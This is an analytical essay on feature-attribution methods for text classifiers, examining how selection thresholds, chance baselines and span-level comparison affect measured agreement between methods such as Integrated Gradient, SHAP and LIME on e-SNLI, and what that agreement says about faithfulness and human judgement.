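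The test is a little unfair to them, though. The formula for random sets reproduces all six baselines in that column to within about .01, so the baselines mostly reflect how many tokens each method selects. Integrated Gradient's baseline is based on two sets of about seven tokens, but its agreement with Partition SHAP is based on a set of seven and a set of four or five, which would overlap less by chance. A baseline calculated for each pair would be roughly .57 to .59 for Integrated Gradient, and its actual agreement is .58 to .59. It therefore agrees with the other methods about as much as expected by chance, not less.

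Kamp and colleagues did not run the shuffled test with a fixed k, but their figures suggest that Integrated Gradient would probably have passed it narrowly at a fixed k of 4, the baseline that dynamic k was meant to improve on. Dynamic k raised Integrated Gradient's agreement with other methods by at most .02 over that baseline. Without it, agreement with each method was at least about .56, compared with chance agreement of .54 or .55.

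### The mean of positive scores

When the threshold is the mean of the positive scores, no method falls below its baseline. All six methods select between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens, so the baselines compare sets of about the right size, which nearly eliminates the unfairness. Kamp and colleagues recommend this threshold, partly because it ignores peaks among the negative scores.

The best evidence that dynamic k raises agreement beyond chance is that agreement between Partition SHAP and LIME rises from .78 to .81 even though both methods select fewer tokens. Smaller sets overlap less by chance, so set size can't explain this increase. The stricter threshold must remove tokens on which the two methods tended to disagree.

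The result is much weaker for the methods that failed before. A method passes if its agreement does not fall below the baseline, and the lowest agreement for four of the six methods only equals the baseline. These four include Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient, whose highest agreement with any method is .58, which is .03 above the baseline. Partition SHAP and LIME each show no more agreement with at least one of these two methods than shuffled scores would.

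A threshold is also more likely to pass if researchers pick it from several candidates on the same data. The median of positive scores, which selects about 1.5 more tokens per sentence on average, fails on tokens for Partition SHAP, LIME and Vanilla Gradient, but only by .01 each time. Differences this small could change with another model. Kamp and colleagues could have checked this because they trained ten models, but the published baselines come from one model.

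Chance-corrected scores call for caution because they can look far more stable over a few training runs than they are. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) measured how well attributions recover known binding sites in models that read DNA, retraining each model several times. For one protein, the scores of the first three runs differed by only .009, but two further runs scored about .17 lower, although the models were equally accurate.

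### Preferences for kinds of words

Two methods can agree less often than expected by chance if they tend to select different kinds of tokens. Kamp and colleagues found that the methods and annotators fall into two groups, which differ in how often their top four tokens include punctuation, stop words (common words such as "the" and "is") and particular parts of speech. One group contains Integrated Gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient × Input, and the other contains the remaining three methods and the annotators.

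Chi-square tests, which check whether proportions differ by more than chance would explain, found significant differences in 25 of 36 comparisons between the groups and none within the groups. Of the 11 between-group comparisons that showed no significant difference, six involved Integrated Gradient × Input, which Kamp and colleagues place between the groups.

The tests found no differences within the groups, but this result is less convincing than it seems. The test statistic for parts of speech is exactly zero for Partition SHAP and LIME, and thousands of sentences are unlikely to produce identical proportions. The tests probably used rounded percentages instead of the full counts, which would make them miss small differences.

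The clearest case is the two-word noun phrase, such as "the ships", where Vanilla Gradient almost always selected the noun and Gradient × Input often selected the determiner. Kamp and colleagues counted only phrases in which each method selected at least one word. Vanilla Gradient selected 57% of the words in these phrases and Gradient × Input 60%, so they selected both words in only about 14% and 20% of the phrases, respectively. Usually each method selected just one word. When one selects "the" and the other selects "ships", a comparison of tokens shows complete disagreement about the phrase.

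Some of these biases persist even when the data contain no pattern to learn. When Kamp, Bakker and Blok used random punctuation with random labels, Integrated Gradient still showed a bias towards full stops on ModernBERT. This bias can't reflect anything useful for the task, but it may not come from the attribution method alone, since the model and its random starting weights also affect such biases.

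A bias shared by two methods can have the opposite effect and raise their agreement above the shuffled baseline. Suppose two methods select nouns in every sentence, regardless of what the model did. Shuffling moves scores from nouns to articles and full stops, so the methods would agree much more with each other than with shuffled copies. They would pass the test without finding anything specific to the sentence.

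Han and Kim deal with a similar problem caused by position. Binding sites of the protein CTCF tend to lie near the middle of the DNA sequences the model reads. The expected overlap between a random guess and a site is .039 if the site can be anywhere, but .070 if the calculation accounts for this clustering. A method that always pointed to the middle would therefore seem informative if its overlap were compared with .039.

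*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of models that analyse heart ultrasound, makes the same point about images. Attributions that carry no information about a particular image still have structure because of how the model divides up the picture. The paper therefore recommends measuring the chance level by running random maps through the same processing steps, rather than calculating it from the size of the marked area.

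For text, a stricter baseline could swap scores only between tokens of the same kind, such as nouns or punctuation marks. Another could compare method A's profile for one sentence with method B's profile for a different sentence of the same length. Both would preserve some of the general tendencies in how each method assigns scores, which an ordinary shuffle destroys.

Even a strict shuffle sets a low standard, because it only tests whether two explanations are related at all. Hwang and colleagues use a more demanding reference for rankings. They add varying amounts of noise to a single ranking and measure how far apart the noisy copies are. This shows whether two explanations are as close as noisy copies of the same ranking would be. Partition SHAP and LIME might pass such a test on e-SNLI, but Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input almost certainly wouldn't.

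### Agreement on syntactic spans

Comparing phrases may be fairer if methods often choose different words from the same phrase. Kamp and colleagues divided each sentence into *syntactic spans* with a chunker, a program that splits text into short, non-overlapping phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. A full grammatical analysis would nest phrases inside one another, which is harder to match with a single list of scores. The chunker ignores punctuation, so they made each punctuation mark its own span. The average sentence has 15.3 spans.

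A method targets a span if it selects at least one token in it, and each targeted span counts only once. Kamp and colleagues did not add up the scores within a span, because the methods distribute their scores differently between, for example, a noun and its article.

A 13-token example about shipyard workers motivates the approach. No two methods select the same top four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens appear in at least one top-4 set. Yet the vast majority of methods select at least one token from the phrases "are standing" and "are unloading", so they seem to agree more than a comparison of individual tokens suggests.

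Both observations are close to what chance would produce. Six random selections of four tokens would cover 11.6 of the 13 tokens on average. The tokeniser splits "unloading" in two, so "are unloading" has three tokens, and a random selection of four would include at least one of them 71% of the time. The example therefore illustrates the hypothesis but provides little evidence for it.

With dynamic k, agreement averages .61 on tokens and .69 on spans across the whole dataset. Dynamic k seems to help more on spans than on tokens. Compared with a fixed k of 4, it raises span agreement by up to .07 for pairs that include Integrated Gradient or Gradient × Input, while agreement for the other pairs changes by at most .01.

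Agreement rises most between Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input. Peak detection spreads their selected tokens over more phrases, raising the average number of spans targeted from 3.7 to 6.9 for Integrated Gradient and from 3.6 to 6.5 for Gradient × Input. Kamp and colleagues say they test other thresholds because targeting more spans makes agreement easier.

With 15.3 spans, the formula for random sets gives an expected agreement of .57 for two selections of 3.7 and 3.6 spans, and .64 for selections of 6.9 and 6.5 spans. The difference of .07 equals the largest gain that Kamp and colleagues report. By this estimate, the rise in chance agreement would account for the whole gain in the pair that improved most. The estimate is again based on averages, and it treats all spans as equally likely to be selected.

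### Spans are easier to hit

Kamp and colleagues write that agreeing on tokens and agreeing on spans are "similarly difficult", because the random baselines for a fixed k of 4 are .54 and .57. They conclude that agreement exceeds chance by .12 on spans and by .07 on tokens.

Their own shuffled baselines suggest otherwise: with the mean of all scores as the threshold, they are .56 to .60 on tokens but .64 to .69 on spans. The span baselines are higher partly because dynamic k selects more than four tokens, and probably also because spans differ in length. A random token is three times as likely to fall in a three-token span as in a one-token span, so two random selections tend to include the same long spans. Shuffling lists of zeros and ones doesn't account for this, because it gives every span the same chance of being selected.

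The next table shows the six methods' average agreement and their average shuffled baseline. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the methods achieve, using the same correction as for fixed k.

| Unit | Average agreement | Average shuffled baseline | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | .61 | .58 | .08 |
| Spans | .69 | .66 | .09 |

After correcting for chance, the apparent advantage of spans shrinks to .01, which is too small to mean anything because the published figures have only two decimal places. Han and Kim use the same correction and warn that people sometimes mistake .5 for a natural midpoint of agreement scores. Here .5 is the lowest possible score, and shuffled profiles score .66 on spans.

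With the mean of positive scores, comparing spans instead of tokens seems to help Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input a little. Integrated Gradient's best agreement is .58 on tokens, against a baseline of .55, and .64 on spans, against a baseline of .59. Corrected for the baseline, these are .07 and .12, and Gradient × Input improves by about as much. The other methods do not benefit. Vanilla Gradient's corrected figure falls from .27 to .22, Integrated Gradient × Input's falls slightly, and the figure for Partition SHAP with LIME stays at about .58. The gain for Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input is what one would expect if they often pick a neighbour of the word that another method picks, but their agreement remains low even on spans.

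Feature selection, the choice of which variables to train a model on, has a similar problem with near-duplicate variables. If one run selects a gene and another selects a gene almost perfectly correlated with it, an ordinary overlap measure treats the two as unrelated. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) proposes counting such features as exchangeable.

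Bommert and Rahnenführer's measure subtracts the overlap expected by chance. They estimate this overlap by repeatedly drawing random sets of the same sizes, because it depends on which features resemble each other and so has no general formula. There is no general formula for spans either, because their chance overlap depends on how the sentence divides into phrases. Bommert and Rahnenführer also found that an overlap measure without a correction for chance behaved very differently from the corrected ones.

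### An artefact removed or an artefact added

The results on spans can be read in two ways. The favourable reading is that a fixed k applied to single tokens makes methods appear to disagree when they don't. One method can use two of its four places on "a paper" while another has a place left for "a suit", and "the" and "ships" are treated as unrelated. Peak detection takes one token per group of high scores, and counting spans ignores which token it was. The comparison is then between the parts of the sentence that each method scores highly.

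The invented example fits this reading. Its spans are [The man] [in] [a suit] [is reading] [a paper] and the full stop. With a fixed k of 4, method A targets "The man", "is reading" and "a paper", and method B targets "The man", "in", "a suit" and "a paper". They share two of the five distinct spans, so agreement is .70. With dynamic k, method A targets "The man", "a suit", "is reading" and "a paper", and method B targets "The man", "a suit" and "a paper". They share three of the four distinct spans, and agreement rises to .875.

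| Selection | Agreement on tokens | Chance level | Agreement on spans | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed k of 4 | .67 | .64 | .70 | .71 |
| Dynamic k | .70 | .61 | .875 | .71 |

The chance levels are for random sets of the same sizes. In both rows, one method targets three spans and the other four, so the chance level for spans stays the same and the whole increase comes from which spans the methods target. If dynamic k really removed an artefact, the result would look like this. But the example is a single invented sentence, and random selections of three and four spans out of six would agree this well one time in five.

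On the unfavourable reading, dynamic k adds an artefact of its own. It selects more tokens for the methods that agreed least and spreads them over more phrases, which raises their measured agreement. The published results for the mean of all scores fit this reading much better. The gains on tokens are no larger than expected by chance, the largest gain on spans is about the size expected by chance, and both methods that gained fail the shuffled test.

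The claim that dynamic k raises agreement beyond chance is better supported when the threshold is the mean of positive scores, because that rule selects no more tokens on average than a fixed k of 4. Partition SHAP and LIME agree more under this rule while selecting fewer tokens. But Kamp and colleagues compare it only with the other thresholds and with shuffled scores, not with a fixed k of 3 or 4, so it may improve on the mean of all scores but not on a fixed k.

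The choice of unit also depends on a judgement about meaning. Counting spans removes a false disagreement when one method highlights "the", another highlights "ships", and both words point to the ships. But it hides a real disagreement when one method highlights "red", another highlights "coat", and the label depends on the colour. Kamp and colleagues accept that choosing a modifier over its noun can matter a lot in other tasks. They consider spans fair for e-SNLI because sentences with different labels should rarely differ by exactly one word, but they don't test this assumption.

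Treating every punctuation mark as its own span could also work against the gradient-based methods, as Kamp and colleagues suggest. If Integrated Gradient selects a full stop because the word before it was important, a comparison of spans still counts a miss. Joining each mark to the preceding phrase would be an easy way to check this, but it would also lengthen the spans and so raise the chance level again.

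### A comparison with matched set sizes

To find out whether dynamic k chooses better tokens, researchers would have to compare it with selections of the same size. Three comparisons would separate the possible explanations:

| Keep the same | Change | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Each method's k for each sentence | Take the k highest scores instead of the peaks | Whether skipping neighbouring tokens helps |
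| Each method's average k | Use it for every sentence | Whether adapting k to the sentence helps |
| The number of spans targeted by each method in each sentence | Choose the spans at random | Whether span agreement exceeds chance |

The first comparison needs only the profiles that researchers already have. In the invented example, A has four peaks and B has three. A's four highest scores and B's three highest give an agreement@k of .70 on tokens, the same as the peaks do, so skipping neighbours makes no difference there. On spans, the highest scores give .75 and the peaks give .875. A small part of that gap is again due to size, because A's four highest scores fall in only three spans and its peaks fall in four. A fair comparison on spans therefore has to match the number of spans as well as the number of tokens.

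The second comparison would fix k at about seven tokens for Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input and about five for Partition SHAP. If dynamic k does no better than these fixed values, its benefit comes from giving each method a suitable average k, and detecting peaks in each sentence is unnecessary. Another useful comparison would set k to a percentage of the sentence's length, because the number of peaks also grows with length.

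Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, provide a suitable measure for all three. Their null model keeps the size of every set and makes every set of that size equally likely. They show that uncorrected measures such as Jaccard overlap are not comparable when set sizes differ, and propose

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w} s_w^2}{\frac{\bar k}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\bar k}{n}\right)}$$

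Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $\bar k$ is the average number selected per method, and $s_w^2$ is the sample variance of the methods' choices on token $w$, coded as 1 if a method selects it and 0 if it doesn't. The variance is zero when all the methods make the same choice. Identical sets score 1, and unrelated sets score about 0, whatever their sizes. The measure works for any number of methods and equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several annotators.

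Correcting for the number of tokens selected doesn't favour either kind of k in advance. On tokens in the invented example, the corrected score rises from .17 with a fixed k of 4 to .34 with dynamic k, while agreement@k rises only from .67 to .70. The correction makes dynamic k look better here because B selects three tokens instead of four. On e-SNLI with the mean of all scores, the correction would work against dynamic k for Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input, which select more tokens than they do with a fixed k.

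Nogueira and colleagues also derive confidence intervals, but these assume that the sets are independent samples, such as selections from repeated runs of one algorithm. Six attribution methods chosen by a researcher are not a random sample of methods, and several share most of their calculation. A better test would be to repeat the comparison on each of the ten trained models and see whether dynamic k wins on most of them.

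## What agreement says about faithfulness and human judgement

A well-chosen k gives a better measurement of how much two methods agree, but it doesn't show whether the model used the tokens they agree on. According to Neely and colleagues, several papers that followed Jain and Wallace's critique of attention nevertheless presented closer agreement with established attribution methods as evidence of greater faithfulness. Kamp, Bakker and Blok give the reasoning behind this, which is that a finding is more likely to be correct when it is confirmed by different means.

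### The argument from independent methods

Suppose that one token in a 20-token sentence matters most to the model. Two methods each find it half the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other 19 tokens. If both methods rank the same token first, the probability that it is the right one is

$$\frac{.5^2}{.5^2 + .5^2/19} = .95$$

Agreement therefore raises the probability from .50 to .95, which is a big improvement for the cost of running a second method.

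The result depends on the mistakes being independent. If both methods pick the first token of the sentence whenever they are wrong, they agree on the first token as often as on the right one, and the probability stays at .50.

The argument also assumes that there is a single correct explanation. Kamp's thesis is consistent with this assumption, since it treats current explanations as approximations of a hidden true one. Neely and colleagues doubt it because several rankings may each describe part of what a model does.

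### Methods that share a design

Some methods are far from independent. In Neely and colleagues' experiments on DistilBERT, only two pairs of methods, Integrated Gradient with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, had a rank correlation above .29 on any dataset. In each pair, one method builds on the other, so much of their agreement comes from shared calculations.

Two methods sometimes agree because they are mathematically equivalent. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) points out that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline is equivalent to Gradient × Input in networks that have no bias terms and use only ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. Perfect agreement between the two methods on such a network is no more informative than the result of one of them.

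Agreement between a gradient-based and a perturbation-based method should be stronger evidence of faithfulness than agreement between two methods of the same type, because the two types tend to fail in different ways. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* faults gradient-based methods because a model's response to a tiny change may not match its response to the changes people care about, such as deleting a word. It faults perturbation-based methods for relying on inputs unlike the training data. Partition SHAP and LIME, the pair that agrees most on e-SNLI, both rely on such inputs, so they could select the same wrong token if DistilBERT reacts strangely to masked text. Vanilla Gradient agrees less with either of them, but its agreement with them is probably better evidence of faithfulness.

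*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives an example of methods failing together, although it concerns 116 features inside a language model instead of tokens. It reports one shared set of results for SHAP, Integrated Gradient and a third method on a linear classifier that reads those features. Their scores had a moderate correlation of .26 with how strongly the output changed when the researchers altered each feature. Their correlation with the direction of the change was −.05, no better than chance. The classifier's own weights reached .41. The three methods agreed, but together they were no better than one at showing which way a feature pushed the output.

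### Different questions about the same model

Two methods can also disagree while both are right. Koenen and Wright argue that this is the main reason for disagreement between methods. They use a regression problem in which the output is the sum of several terms, including $X_1$, which averages 0, and $X_2$, which averages 2. Take an input with $X_1 = 1.5$ and $X_2 = 2$, and suppose that a network has learned the problem perfectly:

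| Method | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.5 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradient, with the average input as baseline | 1.5 | 0 |

Vanilla Gradient measures sensitivity, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient measure contributions relative to different baselines. At k = 1, Gradient × Input selects $X_2$ and Integrated Gradient selects $X_1$, and no choice of k would make either method more correct.

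Interactions between features are another source of legitimate disagreement. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) split a model's output into each feature's individual effect and the extra effects of features in combination. They show that three common methods differ only in how they treat these extra effects. Partial dependence leaves them out, SHAP divides each one equally among the features involved, and permutation importance gives every feature involved the full amount.

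The phrase "not good" is an example of this in text. Suppose that, compared with a fully masked sentence, "not" alone raises the score for a negative label by .10, "good" alone lowers it by .30, and the two together raise it by .60. The separate effects sum to −.20, so the combination adds .80 to that sum.

| How the method counts the combination | not | good |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | .10 | −.30 |
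| Divides it equally | .50 | .10 |
| Gives each word all of it | .90 | .50 |

All three scores for "good" are correct, although the first counts against the label, the second slightly for it and the third strongly for it. The first measures the effect of adding "good" to a blank text, the third measures the effect of removing it from the full text, and the second is the average of the two. A rule that ignores negative scores could never highlight "good" in the first row but could in the other two.

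*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) extends this analysis to groups of features, such as patches of pixels. It proves that interactions between groups cause the disagreements among explanation methods and among measures of faithfulness. Without such interactions, one explanation would be best by every measure of faithfulness the paper considers. If "not good" is one group in the example, its score is .60 under all three ways of counting.

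This is a better reason to compare phrases than the small gains in span agreement on e-SNLI. But the groups have to reflect which words interact in the model, and these may not form grammatical phrases. In a sentence pair, for example, the model may combine a word in the first sentence with a word in the second. If every word interacts with every other, the only group that works is the whole input, which doesn't show which words mattered. Laberge and Ahmad test their grouping on tables and images, so its usefulness for text is still unknown.

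Even without interactions, methods can disagree when features depend on each other. *GRANITE* (2026) shows this for a feature that enters a model linearly. Something similar could happen with "New York" if one method replaces "York" with a mask and another fills the gap with a likely word. The likely word after "New" is often "York", so the second method would often measure little change.

Laberge and colleagues conclude that the three methods they study are trustworthy only when they agree. The methods count interactions differently, so agreement suggests that there are none. Agreement is then evidence that the model's behaviour near the input is simple enough for a list of scores to describe. This is a more defensible use of agreement than treating it as proof that the methods found the right tokens.

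The same reasoning explains why Schwarzschild and colleagues could train networks to make attribution methods agree. Laberge and colleagues note that this training tends to make the model more linear. The attribution methods agree more because the model is simpler, though the methods themselves are unchanged and no more accurate.

### A test with random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok tested whether the method that differs most from the others is also the most biased. They built three datasets of 20-token sequences with random labels. One mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third put a fixed set of different punctuation marks in random order. Each dataset had 8,000 training and 1,000 test examples. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT with ten random seeds each, and both models classified at chance level, as expected with random labels.

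For each of six attribution methods, the researchers recorded the position and type of the top token in every test sequence. They measured a method's *bias* as the distance between its distribution of top tokens and an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. To identify the outlier, they also measured the average distance between each method's distribution and those of the other five.

Three datasets and two models gave six cases. The outlier was also the most biased method by position in all six, and by word type in four. Both exceptions were on the sequences of full stops and commas, where no method had a word-type bias above about .11. Vanilla Gradient was the outlier by position in five cases and by word type in three.

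On e-SNLI, by contrast, Vanilla Gradient belongs to the group of methods that agree better with each other and with people. A researcher who had come to trust it there because it agreed with the majority would have trusted the most biased method here. In a second experiment, the models learned to detect causal statements in three-sentence texts, with an F1 score above .98. For ModernBERT on texts with causal statements, the outlier was Partition SHAP, which had a bias of .11 towards particular sentence positions, compared with .01 for LIME, the method it agreed with most on e-SNLI.

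The results support distrusting an outlier, but they don't justify trusting a majority. If most methods are nearly unbiased, a method far from them must also be far from an even spread, so a method's position bias and its distance from the others are partly bound to match. When most methods are biased, the unbiased one can be the outlier. This nearly happened with ModernBERT on the full stops and commas, where LIME had the lowest position bias (.07) but the second-highest distance from the other methods (.31), after Vanilla Gradient.

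Second, the distances compare whole datasets, not individual explanations. Two methods that each spread their top tokens evenly over all 20 positions would have a distance of zero, even if they had no agreement because they never selected the same token in the same sequence.

It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from the attribution methods rather than the models. Kamp, Bakker and Blok expect it to come from the methods, because the data gave the models nothing to learn about position or word type. But the models were pre-trained on ordinary text and may already have been more sensitive to some positions. If ModernBERT responds most to changes in the first token, Vanilla Gradient's attributions to that token were faithful.

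### Faithfulness measures that missed the bias

To measure faithfulness directly, Kamp, Bakker and Blok calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the sequences of different punctuation marks. All the scores were between −.07 and .01, and Vanilla Gradient's were zero for both models, so the scores did not distinguish a method with a position bias of .44 on BERT from the others.

The scores are near zero because a model that has learned nothing gives nearly the same probability whatever tokens it sees, so removing any token changes little. The researchers suggest using the two measures to check the model instead, since the scores correctly showed that it had found no pattern to exploit. They expect the measures to be only partly reliable for models that have partly learned a task.

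Measures of faithfulness can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which is the error in predicting changes in the output from the scores. They show that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, so researchers have to justify their choice of measure for each use. Anyone who offers agreement as evidence of faithfulness should therefore say which kind of faithfulness they mean.

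### Why one token was enough

A k of 1 suited the causal statements, since a single word such as "because" or "cause" can signal causality. Using the same k for the random sequences kept the two experiments comparable. A random label has no correct number of tokens, so there k = 1 only shows which token each method ranks highest.

A larger k would also have hidden some of the bias. A method that always selects the same positions has a bias of .92 at k = 1 but only .74 at k = 5. At k = 20, every method would select every token, so all the biases would be zero.

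Kamp, Bakker and Blok expect more disagreement and stronger biases among the second to fifth tokens, where the signals are weaker, but they leave testing this to future work. A test would have to compare each bias with the highest value possible for the k used, because a larger k could otherwise make the methods look less biased than they are.

### How many words people mark

Agreement with people is the other common standard, but a rule for choosing k can match the e-SNLI average of 4 ± 3 marked words without finding the right number for each input. Always selecting four tokens gives a root-mean-square error of 3 tokens. A dynamic k with the same mean and standard deviation, but no correlation with the number of words annotators marked in each sentence, would have an error of 4.2 tokens. That correlation would have to be above .5 for the dynamic k to do better than the fixed one.

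The match on e-SNLI could easily be a coincidence, as other datasets show. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* gives the average number of marked tokens for three datasets, with a slightly higher figure for e-SNLI. The last column shows an estimate of how many peaks the mean rule would select if the scores were in random order and a quarter of them were above the mean, which roughly fits Partition SHAP and Vanilla Gradient on e-SNLI.

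| Dataset | Tokens per input | Tokens marked by people | Estimated peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Film reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 160 |

The estimate is close to the number of tokens people marked only for e-SNLI. The peak rule would probably select far fewer tokens than people did in tweets, where they marked half of each tweet. For film reviews, it would select almost three times as many. Real profiles may behave differently, but the estimate gives little reason to expect peak detection can replace human annotations on other datasets.

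A faithful explanation need not contain the same number of tokens as annotators marked. It may need fewer because the model relies on a shortcut, such as the words Bastings and colleagues planted. *A Diagnostic Study* cites earlier findings that models can stay confident when their input is cut to a few words that make no sense to people. A faithful explanation may also need more tokens, because a model can add up weak evidence from many words that annotators would not mark.

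Some labels depend on something being absent from the text. In the experiment on causal statements, the attribution methods selected more function words and punctuation when a text contained no causal statement. It is hard to say what an annotator should mark in such a text, or how many tokens a good explanation would contain.

### Conflicting rankings of plausibility

Studies also disagree about which methods come closest to human judgement. *A Diagnostic Study* tested three types of network on three datasets and found that gradient-based methods performed best overall on tests that included average precision against human rationales. Kamp and colleagues (2024) say that this study and a 2022 study of misogyny detection by Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues reach "fundamentally opposing" conclusions about which methods best match human preferences. Kamp and colleagues' own results on e-SNLI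 favour the perturbation-based methods, with Vanilla Gradient close behind.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok take the conflict as a sign that disagreement depends partly on the task. The choice of k can't fully explain the conflict, because average precision over a full ranking doesn't use k. A researcher therefore can't assume that the most plausible method in one study will be the most plausible for another task.

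Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition for the particular use. This makes sense if the aim is to help content moderators find the offending part of a post. It is risky for choosing between explanations that disagree, because people would tend to reject a faithful explanation that showed the model relying on a shortcut.

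### What readers do with highlighted words

User studies show that the number of visible words matters, but they don't support the advice to keep explanations short. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers parts of 100 film reviews and asked them to guess whether each review was positive or negative. A model selected between 10% and 50% of the words, and the researchers hid the rest. For comparison, other workers saw random words of the same total length.

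Workers who saw 10% of the words were right 61% of the time when the model selected the words, compared with 63% when the words were random. The selected words became more useful as workers saw more of them. At 40%, the F1 score for positive reviews was .81 with selected words and .71 with random ones. Accuracy rose more slowly at greater lengths, and Shen and colleagues suggest that readers have most of the information they need at around 40%.

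For an average film review in the table above, 40% would be about 330 tokens, six times as many as annotators marked. The difference is probably because annotators read the whole review and marked the evidence, whereas the workers had to guess from fragments. Someone who sees highlights within the full text already has the context and may need far fewer highlighted tokens. The experiment also used a model that selects its own rationale, not an attribution method, so 40% is not a recommended k for LIME or SHAP.

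How important a word seems to readers also depends on how strongly the words next to it are highlighted. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate how important a word was to a model, based on colour-coded Wikipedia sentences. With random scores, a strongly coloured word on the left made the rated word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". If the words were unrelated, a strongly coloured neighbour made the rated word seem less important. With real SHAP scores, neighbours still affected the ratings, but left and right neighbours had different effects.

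Peak detection could mislead readers about common phrases because it can highlight "New" or "York" but never both. A reader who sees "York" highlighted next to a plain "New" may think "York" is less important than its score implies. Jacovi and colleagues used shades of colour, so this effect needs testing with on-or-off highlights. Their results suggest that a display should treat common phrases as units, even if the attribution method scores each word separately.

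### One k for display and another for comparison

The number of tokens that suits a reader may be a poor choice for comparing methods. If researchers compared two methods on the top 40% of each review because readers find that length helpful, random selections would already have a feature agreement of .40. A k of 1 helped expose bias in the random sequences, but readers of film reviews would have learned almost nothing from one highlighted word.

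Researchers comparing methods also need to fix the selection rule before they see the results. A display can include extra words that the comparison should leave out. For example, if a method selects "good", the display can highlight "not good" to help readers understand it, but the researchers should still record only "good" as the method's choice. Otherwise, the added words could create agreement that the methods' scores don't support.

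Sometimes the form of the display fixes k in advance. Lenders in the United States must give the principal reasons when they deny a loan. Shanklin and colleagues examine one bank's proposed procedure, which compares possible notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the reasons they list. The fixed length may suit the notice, but it doesn't show that every denial had the same number of important causes.
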